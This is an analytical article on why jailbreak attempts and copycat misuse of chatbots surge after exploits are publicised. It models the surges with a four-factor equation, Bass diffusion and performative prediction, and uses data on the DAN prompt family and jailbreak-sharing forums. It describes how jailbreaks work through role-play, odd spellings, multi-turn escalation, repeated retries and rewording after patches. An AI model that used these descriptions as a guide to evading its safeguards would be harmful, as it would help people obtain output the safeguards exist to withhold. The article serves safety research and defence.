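# Surges in jailbreaks and copycat misuse after AI exploits and incidents are publicised

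## What a publicity-driven surge is and how it is counted

A publicity-driven surge is a rise in attempts to jailbreak or misuse an AI system that follows, and is at least partly caused by, press coverage or viral posts. The typical case involves a public chatbot. The developer tests the model, fixes the weaknesses found, and releases it. Later, someone posts a way around its safeguards, the post spreads, and people who had never thought of attacking the model paste the same text into it. The model is the same one that passed testing, so the question is what has changed and whether testing could have predicted it.

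### Safeguards, jailbreaks and red-teaming

Safeguards are the measures that make an AI system refuse certain requests, such as requests for working malware. They come in layers. In a July 2026 post about its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists four: safety training of the model itself, classifiers (separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests), controls on who gets access, and offline monitoring.

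A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to stop. *Explained*, Kumari's November 2026 primer in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, describes the common methods. A user can wrap the request in a role-play, hide it in odd spellings or another language, or start with harmless questions and work towards the forbidden one over several exchanges.

Many jailbreaks work for only one request, but a universal jailbreak works for many different forbidden requests, so other people can copy it and insert their own. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on attacks against leading models, Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe, as opposed to a single instance of a model saying something toxic. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, the research nonprofit FAR.AI (2026) defines a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of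 the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons.

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before others exploit them. Developers pay specialists to do it, and members of the public also take part. *Ποιοι είναι οι AI jailbreakers* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper To Vima, describes HackAPrompt, a contest with funding from AI companies in which 30,000 people tried to break models within a year. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, draws its attacks from competitions like this and gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In late 2026, the chance for requests about chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

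Finding no jailbreak in such a test is weaker evidence than it may appear. FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks, all assembled from publicly documented techniques, against each of four models and found no universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got the same model to help with cyberattacks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce real crises and that evaluators should disclose what their results leave out. The same limit applies, on a smaller scale, to a viral jailbreak, because a tester can try the prompt but cannot reproduce a crowd of people trying it.

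The best-known jailbreak is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a role-play prompt for ChatGPT that circulated from the winter of 2022–23. It asks the chatbot to play a character who need not obey OpenAI's rules. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord (a chat platform), websites and open datasets. It found that the prompt family around the original DAN, a cluster of near-identical texts, was the earliest and most widely spread. Users wrote many variants, the press covered it, and the name remained in use after the models it first targeted were superseded. Kumari (2026) still uses it as a standard example, and *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of requests about crimes under U.S. law, includes it among its test attacks.

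### Copying a technique and copying an act

Some users copy a publicised technique, for example by pasting the DAN jailbreak prompt into ChatGPT, and what they then ask for may have nothing to do with what the prompt's author wanted. Others read that a swindler had a chatbot write his letters and ask for similar ones. They are copying an act, and may not need a jailbreak to do it.

The share of plain requests that succeed depends on the model and the subject. As a control, Shen and colleagues put their forbidden questions to six models of 2023 with no jailbreak. Five of the models answered between 41% and 60% of the time, and the sixth, an open model named Dolly, answered 86% of the time. These averages exaggerate the danger because much of the compliance came on topics such as political lobbying, legal opinion and financial advice, which OpenAI's usage policy then restricted. The five models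 answered questions about illegal activity less often. Safeguards have also improved considerably since, but gaps between them remain. Anthropic says that Fable 5's cyber classifiers do not cover fraud and scams that involve no malware, and that separate classifiers cover some of what these leave out.

Copied prompts are easier to count than copied acts. Researchers can search logs for a copied prompt because its text stays nearly the same each time. People who copy an act word the request themselves, so it is hard to tell them from people who had the idea on their own. Developers can block a known prompt, but that does not stop people who ask in plain words.

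### The four factors

The number of forbidden answers that a system gives out in some period is the product of four quantities:

harmful outputs = users × share who try × attempts per person × attack success rate

This holds by definition. Suppose that U people use the system in a given week. A of them are adversarial users, meaning people who try to get output that the safeguards forbid, whether from curiosity or to do harm. Together they make T attempts, and S of the attempts succeed. Then

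S = U × (A/U) × (T/A) × (S/T)

and on the right everything except S cancels. The equation explains nothing by itself. It is bookkeeping, and its use is that any rise in harmful outputs has to appear in at least one of the four factors. The invented figures below show why it pays to keep them apart.

| | Week before the post | Week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000,000 | 11,000,000 | × 1.1 |
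| Share who try | 0.1% | 0.3% | × 3 |
| Attempts per person | 5 | 3 | × 0.6 |
| Attack success rate | 2% | 10% | × 5 |
| Attempts in total | 50,000 | 99,000 | × 2 (roughly) |
| Harmful outputs | 1,000 | 9,900 | × 9.9 |

In this case, attempts double but harmful outputs rise almost tenfold, because the newcomers have a more effective prompt than existing users had. With a less effective prompt, the same newcomers could have doubled the number of attempts while producing very few harmful outputs.

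"Harmful output" in this equation means an answer that the safeguards forbid, even if it does no harm. Anthropic rates a jailbreak as merely informational if it gives an attacker no more capability than tools already available. Its example is the software flaw Log4Shell. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same answer today would rate zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

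The fourth factor needs the most care, since researchers use "attack success rate" for two different things. The equation calls for successes divided by attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that a common version counts requests instead: a request scores as a success if any of up to K tries at it gets through. For independent tries that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

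1 − (1 − p)^K

so that an attack which works 1% of the time reaches about 60% over 90 tries without having become any better. Putting that 60% into the equation and then multiplying by 90 attempts per person counts the retries twice. It predicts 54 harmful outputs per adversarial user where the true expectation is 0.9.

How replies are judged matters just as much. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages that are rare in training data and tried them on three small open models. The attack worked in 144 of 150 cases when they counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but in only 4 when a second AI model scored whether the reply was specific and convincing. Many of the replies had only translated the request back into English. Success rates from before and after a viral post are therefore comparable only if the replies were judged in the same way.

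### How publicity moves each factor

A story about a chatbot that will say anything can bring it new users, and some of them will come to try the jailbreak.

Publicity can raise the share of people who try a jailbreak, mainly by reducing the money and skill they need. FAR.AI estimated that finding a working universal jailbreak cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Once someone posts one, others can use it without paying to find it or knowing how to find jailbreaks. Anthropic's proposed severity scale for cyber jailbreaks includes discoverability as one of its four axes. A technique gets the full score on that axis once it is public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so publication alone can raise the rating. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, included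 a similar factor, "ease of discovery", in the framework it released in November 2026. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likens that framework to CVSS, the usual scoring system for software vulnerabilities. Such scores grade what a jailbreak could do and how easily people could get it, but they don't estimate how many people will get it.

A surge can raise or lower the average number of attempts per person. Curious people who try once and leave lower it, while a post claiming that the trick works "if you keep trying" raises it. Repeated attempts are more likely to produce a success. At the 1.4% success rate per attempt that Gray Swan gives for GPT-6.2 Astra, fifty independent attempts would have about an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and a person who learns from each refusal may do better. iAfrica's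 *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* notes that in Gray Swan's tests the safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. Repeating a request without changing it can also work. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2, an old and small open model, a hundred times each. Half of the requests drew at least one answer that the stricter judge counted as a success, whereas none had in the main benchmark.

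The success rate rises when a good prompt replaces bad ones, and it falls when the developer reads the same post and blocks the prompt. Shen and colleagues saw the rate fall in the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023, where 71% of the jailbreak prompts they tested succeeded less than a tenth of the time. When they changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 48% back up to 86%. A patch can therefore lower the success rate for a few days, until someone slightly rewords the prompt.

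Testing before release gives direct evidence about only one of the four, the success rate, and only for the attacks that the testers thought to try. If the public tries different attacks, the inputs have changed (a distribution shift), and the test result no longer describes actual use.

### Why posts, searches and headlines are poor measures

Outsiders rarely see jailbreak attempts, so they count what they can see, such as posts about jailbreaks. A post doesn't show how many people used the jailbreak it describes. Post counts can also mislead when comparing forums. Shen and colleagues extracted 176 jailbreak prompts from 163,549 posts on the general subreddit r/ChatGPT, and 225 from 1,602 posts on the specialist r/ChatGPTJailbreak. Ranking the two by number of posts would have put r/ChatGPT first, although it yielded fewer jailbreak prompts.

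The number of prompts in such archives also changes for reasons unrelated to how many people are attempting jailbreaks. The website JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023, so a graph of its new entries falls to zero that summer regardless of what its readers were doing. From September 2023, at least three quarters of the jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues collected came from websites, whereas most had previously come from Reddit and Discord. Someone who watched only Reddit could have mistaken this move for a loss of interest. Some Discord users also asked one another not to share prompts on public sites, for fear of detection, so a low count of public posts can reflect deliberate concealment.

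Search queries come from would-be imitators, but also from students, journalists and other curious people. News stories reflect what editors find interesting, and reporters may write about a jailbreak because many people are already using it. All of these counts can help to date a burst of attention. Estimating the number of attempts from them requires a conversion rate, which is likely to shift when a topic goes viral and the audience changes.

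### What evidence of a surge requires

Showing a surge requires a baseline of attempts per day or week, covering a long enough period before the event to reveal the trend and normal variation. It also requires a date for the publicity event. That date can be hard to choose because a jailbreak may circulate on a small forum for weeks before a newspaper notices it, and the choice determines which attempts count as "before".

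The next step is to count attempts, including failed ones, using the same method throughout. The developer's logs are the natural source, but blocked requests are a poor proxy for attempts because classifiers also block harmless requests. Anthropic says it deliberately set a wide "safety margin" for Fable 5, accepting more false alarms as a result. If a developer widens the margin after a jailbreak makes the news, or adds a rule to detect the published prompt, blocks will rise even if nobody's behaviour has changed.

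The last and hardest requirement is to exclude other causes. A product launch brings new users, some of whom will misuse it. A contest with prizes produces thousands of attempts that have little to do with the news, and researchers who run DAN through a benchmark add more. The usual method is a comparison with something the publicity did not affect, such as a similar chatbot or another prompt family. If attempts on the publicised system triple while attempts on the comparison system grow by half, the best estimate of the effect is a doubling (3 ÷ 1.5), provided that the two would otherwise have grown at the same rate. The comparison can fail because people reuse jailbreaks on other models. FAR.AI warns that attackers refused by one system can redirect the request to another, which would inflate the comparison figure and make the surge look smaller than it was.

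DAN, the most famous case, fits these requirements badly. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the service had 100 million monthly users about two months later. The earliest DAN-family prompt in Shen and colleagues' collection dates from 8 January 2023, in the middle of that growth. There was hardly any baseline, and a count of attempts would have climbed steeply that winter even without press coverage of DAN. Dividing by the number of users only partly corrects for this, since the people who joined in February may have differed from those who joined in the first week.

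## How publicity can change who is using a system: simple models

Publicity about a jailbreak can change a chatbot's users in three ways, even if the model stays the same. Existing users may try the exploit. For example, someone who had used the chatbot only for homework sees a screenshot and pastes in the prompt. New users may sign up because of the exploit. People who were already attacking the system may get a better tool, so their attempts succeed more often even though the number of adversarial users hasn't grown.

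### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 0.2%, or 2,000 people, are adversarial. Each of them makes 10 attempts a week and 1% of the attempts succeed, so the chatbot gives 200 harmful outputs a week. Then a jailbreak prompt goes viral, and 1% of the other 998,000 users copy it. These 9,980 people make 2 attempts each, and 20% of the attempts succeed, adding 3,992 harmful outputs.

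Attempts have doubled, from 20,000 to 39,960, while successes have risen about 21-fold, from 200 to 4,192. Of the four factors, the number of users is unchanged, the share who try is up sixfold, attempts per attacker have fallen to a third of their earlier level, and the average success rate has risen from 1% to 10.5%. The original 2,000 attackers still succeed only 1% of the time, but a developer who looked only at the average might conclude that the safeguards had weakened against everyone.

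Suppose instead that the developer patches the model before anyone copies the prompt, cutting the prompt's success rate from 20% to 2%. The copiers still get about 399 harmful outputs, so the weekly total is three times what it was before the prompt went viral.

The other two routes can lead to nearly the same total. The table's third row assumes that 10,000 people sign up to try the prompt and use it twice each. The fourth row assumes that the original attackers switch to it and nobody else does.

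| | Users | People who try | Attempts | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before publicity | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200 |
| Existing users copy the prompt | 1,000,000 | 11,980 | 39,960 | 4,192 |
| New users arrive for it | 1,010,000 | 12,000 | 40,000 | 4,200 |
| Existing attackers switch to it | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 4,000 |

Someone who counted only attempts would see a doubling in two of these cases and no change in the last. The developer could tell the cases apart by checking its logs for how old the accounts are and whether their users had tried anything similar before.

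The result depends heavily on the assumption that 1% of users copy the prompt, which is the figure a tester is least likely to know. If 0.1% copy it, the extra harmful outputs fall to 399, the same as with the patch. If 5% copy it, they rise to 19,960.

### The Bass model

The example says nothing about timing, and a patch that arrives after most people have tried the prompt prevents little. The standard simple model of how a new thing spreads through a population comes from marketing. Frank Bass set it out in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on sales data for eleven products. For a jailbreak prompt, it reads

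n(t) = [p + q × N(t)/M] × [M − N(t)]

Here M is the number of people who will ever try the prompt, N(t) is the number who have tried it by day t, and n(t) is the number who try it for the first time on that day. The first bracket is the chance that a person who has yet to try it does so that day, and the second is the number of such people.

The chance that someone who has not yet tried the prompt will try it has two parts. The coefficient p covers influences from outside the group of users, such as press coverage, and stays the same however many people have already tried the prompt. The coefficient q covers imitation, and its effect grows with the share of people who have already tried the prompt. This includes viral sharing, because each new user can post a screenshot that brings in others.

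*The Bass Model*, a technical note for marketers by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, describes the two shapes the adoption curve can take. If p is larger than q, adoption is highest on the first day and then falls, as with ticket sales for a blockbuster film. If q is larger, adoption starts slowly, climbs to a peak and then declines. The table gives an invented example of each, in which 10,000 people eventually try the prompt.

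| | Led by the press | Led by sharing |
|---|---|---|
| p, per day | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| q, per day | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| First tries per day at the start | 2,000 | 20 |
| Peak | At the start | Day 11, about 1,260 a day |
| Share who have tried it by day 7 | 83% | 11% |
| Share who have tried it by day 14 | 98% | 82% |

Suppose that each person makes two attempts on the day they first hear of the prompt, and that a patch on day 7 cuts the prompt's success rate from 20% to 2%. Without the patch, each surge would produce 4,000 harmful outputs. With it, the press-led surge still produces about 3,400 and the sharing-led surge about 800. In this example, a developer who needs a week to respond can prevent most of the harmful outputs from a surge that spreads by word of mouth, but only about 15% of those from a surge that begins with press coverage.

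Real surges mix the two, as when a newspaper reports on a screenshot that is already circulating and readers then share the article. Press attention also comes in bursts, whereas p is a constant. Lilien and colleagues describe a 1994 generalised version by Bass, Krishnan and Jain, which multiplies the whole right-hand side by a factor that rises when advertising increases. If news coverage works like advertising, a burst of it speeds up imitation as well as direct adoption. But M stays fixed in this version, so publicity only brings forward attempts that people would have made anyway.

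Software security offers some evidence on whether that is realistic. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a 2015 study by Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham, used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms to compare software flaws that their finders had announced to everyone at once (full disclosure) with flaws that they had first reported privately. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and spread to more of the target firms, but the total number of attacks was about the same. In a post for LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham add that attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner, which they take as a sign that defenders had moved faster too.

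The same may not be true of jailbreaks. People who attack company networks were presumably looking for flaws already, so an announcement mainly changes which flaw they use and when. Much of the audience for a viral jailbreak had no plan to attack anything, so publicity probably raises M as well as the speed. The defence also differs, since each firm has to install a software fix itself, whereas the developer of a hosted chatbot can patch it for everyone at once.

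### How a surge ends

The basic Bass model leaves out patches and boredom, so a surge ends only when everyone who would ever try the prompt has tried it. It was originally a model of first purchases, so it counts first uses and does not represent how long people continue.

Epidemic models fill this gap with a rate of recovery. Let A be the number of people currently using the prompt, and suppose that a fraction c of them give up each day, from boredom or because it no longer works. Suppose also that only current users inspire imitators. Early on, when hardly anyone has tried the prompt and the press has not noticed it, the number of users changes by roughly

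(q − c) × A per day

The prompt spreads if q is larger than c and dies out if q is smaller. If q is 0.5 and people stay interested for five days on average (c = 0.2), the number of users doubles about every 2.3 days. If a patch makes people give up after one day on average (c = 1), the number halves about every 1.4 days, even though some attempts still succeed. A patch can therefore stop a prompt from spreading without blocking it completely, if it makes the prompt frustrating enough to use.

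A patch can also lower q, since people post that a trick has stopped working. Lilien and colleagues mention extensions of the Bass model that include negative word of mouth, and give the film *Waterworld* as an example. Users counteract the patch by rewording the trick. Each new version that works starts its own adoption curve, among people who already know what it is for.

### Performative prediction

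The Bass model describes a crowd but not the system it is attacking. Performative prediction, a theory from machine learning, starts from the system. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for predictions that influence what they predict. In the paper's example, a bank charges a loan applicant a higher interest rate because its model rates the applicant as risky, and the higher rate makes default more likely.

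In ordinary machine learning, a developer tests a model on data from some fixed distribution D, meaning a fixed mix of cases. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with a distribution map D(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) is the mix of cases that appears once that model is in use. The number that matters to the developer is then the performative risk,

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ)

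where ℓ is the loss, a score for how badly the model handles a case. For a chatbot, Z can be a request, and ℓ can be 1 if the answer is one that the safeguards forbid and 0 if not. The performative risk is then the share of requests in actual use that draw a forbidden answer. A test before release measures something else, namely the same average over requests that testers wrote or that users sent to an earlier model. The paper calls an average of this mixed kind, with one model's data and another model's answers, the decoupled performative risk. The difference between the two figures is the error in the forecast.

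The theory applies to chatbots by extension, because they don't predict their users' behaviour in the way the bank does. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, extends the theory in the same way to adversarial attacks in general, in which someone changes an input as little as possible to get a different result.

In performative prediction, the deployed model causes the distribution shift. When users flock to a prompt because it works on a particular model, they would have sent different requests to another one. A chatbot also gets more homework questions at exam time, but that shift would happen whichever version was running. Perdomo and colleagues use the broader term concept drift for shifts from any source. A developer can prepare for exam season by collecting last year's requests, but no earlier data contain a prompt that someone wrote to exploit the new model.

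The original theory has a serious limitation when applied to publicity, because it requires that deploying the same model at two different times gives the same data. In a viral surge, the requests change between Monday and Friday even though the model stays the same.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, remove that requirement. In their version, the next mix of cases depends on the model and also on the current mix:

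d′ = Tr(d; θ)

In one of their examples, several groups learn about a new model at different speeds, so the data can keep shifting long after the model has stopped changing. In another, each round closes a fixed fraction δ of the remaining gap between the data and the full response. If δ is 0.3 a day, users are 30% of the way to their full response after one day, 66% after three and 92% after a week. A developer who assumed that misuse would stay at its first-day level would be badly wrong.

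The Bass model gives this steady closing of a gap when q is zero, so it suits news from a central source better than word of mouth. The general form of Tr also allows for word of mouth, since d includes the number of people who already use a prompt. But the paper's main guarantees assume that, under a fixed model, two starting points move closer together over time, so that users eventually settle on one response. In early viral spread, the gap widens instead, because a prompt with 20 users gains more new ones per day than a prompt with 10.

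*Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) describes a version closer to the worked example. Each group of users has its own fixed kind of data, and only the proportions of the groups change, depending on how accurate the model is for each. We can apply this to jailbreaks by treating ordinary and adversarial users as two groups, each sending its usual kind of request. A working exploit makes the system more rewarding for adversarial users, so their share grows, and a patch makes it less rewarding, so their share shrinks. This leaves out people who switch groups, such as a homework user who pastes in a jailbreak.

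Reporting on a system can change its data even if nobody changes the model. None of these versions has a separate symbol for what the public knows, but we can add one by writing D(θ, r), where r is the published information about the model's weaknesses. A newspaper article changes r without changing θ, and so does a developer's own safety report if it describes an attack in enough detail to copy. A forecast can also turn out wrong because someone acted on it, as when a developer predicts that a prompt will spread and patches it the same day.

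Perdomo and colleagues also study what happens if a developer repeatedly retrains a model on the data that the previous version attracted, which resembles a cycle of patches and new jailbreaks. They prove that the process settles down if the loss function is sufficiently well behaved and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. Jailbreaks may well violate the second condition, because a change as small as blocking one phrase can send a whole forum to a different prompt. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops that condition and shows that a broad class of learning methods settles down however the data respond to the model. Like the original theory, it still assumes that the data depend only on the current model. Once the process settles down, retraining on the current attacks would bring no further improvement, but the number of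 harmful outputs can still be far above the lowest achievable.

### Which numbers anyone has measured

Each of these models needs numbers, and for jailbreaks most of them are missing.

The share of people who try to jailbreak a chatbot is the best documented, though only by self-report. In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert (2025, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*) surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least once a week. About 28% of those who answered said they had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused, 114 of them once and 117 several times. Roughly equal numbers did so for entertainment, out of curiosity about the chatbot's limits, and to get a particular piece of information.

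This is far above the 0.2% in the worked example, but it measures something much broader. Grosse and Ebert asked whether people had ever jailbroken a chatbot, not whether they had done so that week, and counted any attempt to get past a refusal, including one by a respondent writing a book with a gory scene. They did not ask whether people had copied a published prompt, so the answers give no estimate of p or q. The answers do suggest that willingness is common, since about two thirds of the 351 people who had met a refusal had tried to get around it. Most of the public may therefore lack a working method rather than the willingness to use one, and a viral post supplies that method. In a regression, none of the characteristics tested, including how long someone had used chatbots, predicted who had jailbroken one. The higher rates reported by very recent and very long-standing users are therefore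 weak evidence that people sign up in order to experiment.

Other work assumes the share. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) includes a model much like the worked example, in which each incoming request is harmful with probability p_h and otherwise benign. The user of the formula has to supply p_h. The model estimates the chance of at least one successful jailbreak, which is of little use for detecting a surge on a large service because, with 200 successes a week before any publicity, that chance is already close to 100%.

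Many jailbreak success rates have been published, but they are hard to apply to the worked example. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorted the attacks from a human red-teaming challenge into seven families and found success rates from 9.4%, for encoding and obfuscation, to 17.2%, for what it calls data poisoning. The best family was therefore less than twice as successful as the worst, whereas the viral prompt in the worked example is twenty times as successful as what attackers used before. Family averages may hide individual prompts that work much better, though, and the exceptional prompts are the ones that go viral. Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attack methods, so the best prompt for a curious person who tries twice may not be the best for a persistent attacker.

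There is very little research on the spread itself. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025), a study of more than 2 million conversations, calls the question of how jailbreaks originate and evolve in practice "largely unexplored". *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) models novice and experienced users, but it assumes their habits instead of estimating them. A brief search found no research since 2025 that fits a diffusion or epidemic model to jailbreak or misuse data, although such work may exist.

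Marketing estimates of p and q are unsuitable for jailbreaks. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, part of an online guide to marketing research, gives average yearly rates of up to 0.03 for p and between 0.38 and 0.53 for q. With p at 0.03 and q at 0.38, adoption peaks after about six years, when the chatbot would be long out of use. Jailbreaks also compete with one another, and many circulate in closed groups, whereas the Bass model assumes that a product has no close competitors and that everyone in the population can influence everyone else.

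Borrowing the numbers from an earlier jailbreak would be more sensible, but Lilien and colleagues warn of a bias, because most of the available records describe products that succeeded. A forecast based on DAN would predict a surge for every new prompt, including the great majority that nobody copies. Another option is to estimate p and q from the surge itself. This requires at least four observations, according to the note, but in the press-led surge above, 61% of the people who would ever try the prompt have already done so by the end of the fourth day.

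## Archives of the communities that share jailbreaks

Fitting a diffusion curve to a jailbreak requires a dated record of everyone who tried it, which only developers have. Outsiders have posts from the communities that share jailbreaks. These posts carry a date and usually a username, so they can show who passed a jailbreak on, and where and when it spread across the internet.

### How Shen and colleagues built their collection

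The most detailed account of this sharing, by Shen and colleagues, covers ChatGPT's first year. They gathered 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from 14 sources, and classed 1,405 of them (9.3%) as jailbreaks. Of the 7,308 accounts that posted prompts, 803 posted at least one jailbreak. *JailbreaksOverTime* later reused these data.

| Platform | Sources | Jailbreak prompts |
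|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 3 subreddits | 425 |
| Discord | 6 servers | 469 |
| Prompt websites | AIPRM, FlowGPT, JailbreakChat | 509 |
| Open datasets | 2 | 2 |

The researchers mostly relied on posters to identify jailbreaks. On r/ChatGPT and r/ChatGPTPromptGenius, they used posts labelled as jailbreaks, and on r/ChatGPTJailbreak they considered every post. On Discord, they looked through the 20 largest servers that matched the search term "ChatGPT" and kept six that had channels for collecting prompts. Software then extracted prompts that followed a standard format, such as a table, and two of the researchers checked the results by hand. As a further test, three people independently sorted 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts, and they almost always agreed.

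A "jailbreak" in this collection is therefore any text that somebody offered as one, whether or not it worked. The method also misses prompts that people posted without a label or as a screenshot. Missing the screenshots is a problem for studying viral spread, since they are one of the main ways a jailbreak reaches people outside the forums.

To find out which prompts were copies of which, Shen and colleagues compared every pair by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. They converted this into a similarity score and linked two prompts if the score was above 0.5. Of the 986,310 pairs among 1,405 prompts, only about 4,500 (0.457%) were linked. They then used a standard algorithm (Louvain) to look for groups with many links inside them and few between them, and found 131 prompt families. Three other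 algorithms gave between 127 and 140, so the number depends little on the choice of algorithm.

These families track the copying of text. Someone who liked the idea behind DAN and wrote a new version from scratch would probably start a new family, even though the idea had spread. The collection therefore understates how often people imitate ideas, and when a family seems to die out, people may still be using its idea in prompts with different wording.

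### From one subreddit to the rest of the internet

The first prompt of the original DAN family appeared on r/ChatGPTPromptGenius, a subreddit for exchanging prompts, on 8 January 2023. Variants appeared on other subreddits and on Discord from 9 February. Prompt families usually reached websites last, on average 23 days after first appearing on Reddit or Discord.

The apparent one-month gap may be partly an artefact of how posts were labelled, so a developer who read the right subreddit may have had less than a month's warning. The earliest jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues extracted from r/ChatGPT and r/ChatGPTJailbreak both date from February 2023. If somebody posted a copy of DAN on r/ChatGPT in January without the right label, it would not be in the data, and the prompt would seem to have stayed in one place for longer than it did.

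Some of the delay on websites has a simpler explanation. Fortune (April 2023) reported that Albert, who ran JailbreakChat, wrote some jailbreaks himself and collected others from Reddit and other forums. The site could only post the collected prompts after they had appeared on those forums. Albert also sent a newsletter to several thousand followers, which the Bass model would count as outside influence, like the press.

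The order changed during the year. Two of the 11 largest families, both begun after May 2023, appeared only on FlowGPT. Users there had started to package jailbreaks with a model so that visitors could use them without copying anything, and the forums served more to advertise these packages. A forecaster who relied on the spring pattern, in which websites lagged Reddit by three weeks, would have been monitoring the wrong platform by the autumn.

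Secrecy slowed the spread of one family of jailbreak prompts, which the researchers named "Anarchy". It began on Discord in April 2023 and took 109 days to reach websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, which puts its arrival there in late August. Its users were among the Discord users who asked one another to keep prompts off public sites. The Bass model does not account for this secrecy. It assumes that everyone who has tried a product helps to spread it, but people who want a jailbreak to keep working have a reason to keep it to themselves.

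### One-off posters and persistent ones

Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 (78.7%) shared only one. Another 28 accounts shared jailbreaks over more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most active account, on Discord, refined and shared 36 jailbreaks across three servers between February and October 2023, and quickly began targeting GPT-4 and Google's Bard when those models came out.

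Those 28 accounts, 3.5% of the total, supplied roughly 250 prompts, a little under a fifth of the collection. If each of the one-off posters contributed a single prompt, they supplied about 45%. The small core was important, but other accounts posted most of the prompts. Some sources also relied on a few accounts much more than others did. Three accounts posted all 61 jailbreaks on the Discord server Spreadsheet Warriors, whereas 183 accounts posted the 225 on r/ChatGPTJailbreak.

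Because these figures count accounts rather than people, anyone who used different names on Reddit and Discord would count twice. This inflates the number of one-off posters and hides some of the persistent ones.

### Whether jailbreaks spread because they work

About nine in ten families contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared each of these small families on two sources over 42 days, while 24 accounts shared each larger family on seven sources over 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that effectiveness may explain the difference, because people pass on prompts that work and others write variants of them, while prompts that fail to catch on soon disappear. Comments under shared prompts are consistent with this explanation, since they often discussed whether the prompt worked.

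Part of the difference, though, arises because the researchers defined large families as those with many prompts. A single prompt posted once has one account, one source and almost no duration, while a family of 30 will almost certainly have more of each. The comparison would have come out in the same direction if people had copied prompts at random.

Success rates are better evidence of whether effectiveness decides which prompts spread. Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the 11 largest families, and 129 chosen at random from the rest, on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. Prompts from the large families got a forbidden answer 69% of the time and the others 64%. The same questions with no jailbreak got one 41% of the time. If effectiveness decided which prompts spread, we would expect a gap wider than five points between the large families and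 the rest.

However, about 67% of the prompts from large families succeeded more than 80% of the time, compared with 39% of the rest. The large families must therefore also have included some very poor prompts that pulled their average down. Two explanations fit this pattern equally well. People may have copied a prompt because it was good, and some of them made it worse. Or a prompt may have become famous for some other reason, such as a catchy name, and hundreds of people then modified it, producing a few excellent versions and many bad ones.

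Separating these explanations would require testing the first prompt of every family on the model that was current when the prompt appeared, then checking whether the results predicted how many copies followed. The test would have to include families that disappeared immediately, because comparing 11 successful families with each other shows little about why they succeeded.

Effectiveness alone did not make a prompt spread. Of the 129 prompts from smaller families, 16 worked more than 95% of the time but did not spread widely. Eight of the 16 came from Discord and only two from Reddit, which suggests that some stayed obscure because few outsiders saw them. Most likely, working at all helps a prompt get its first few copies, and further spread depends more on where it is posted and who picks it up. My reading of these results would be wrong if GPT-3.5 changed between when a prompt was posted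 and when it was tested.

### The update of November 2023

The same tests, run on later versions of GPT-3.5, give a before-and-after picture of a patch.

| GPT-3.5 version | No jailbreak | Large families, average | Smaller families, average | Best prompt, large families | Best prompt, smaller families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 61% | 100% | 100% |
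| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 16% | 48% | 87% |

The June version changed almost nothing, but the November version blocked most of the prompts from the large families. With some of these prompts attached, the model even refused to say what 1 + 1 is. OpenAI had apparently added a safeguard that responded mainly to the jailbreak and little to the question. As a result, people who pasted in a famous jailbreak that November did worse, on average, than people who asked the question directly.

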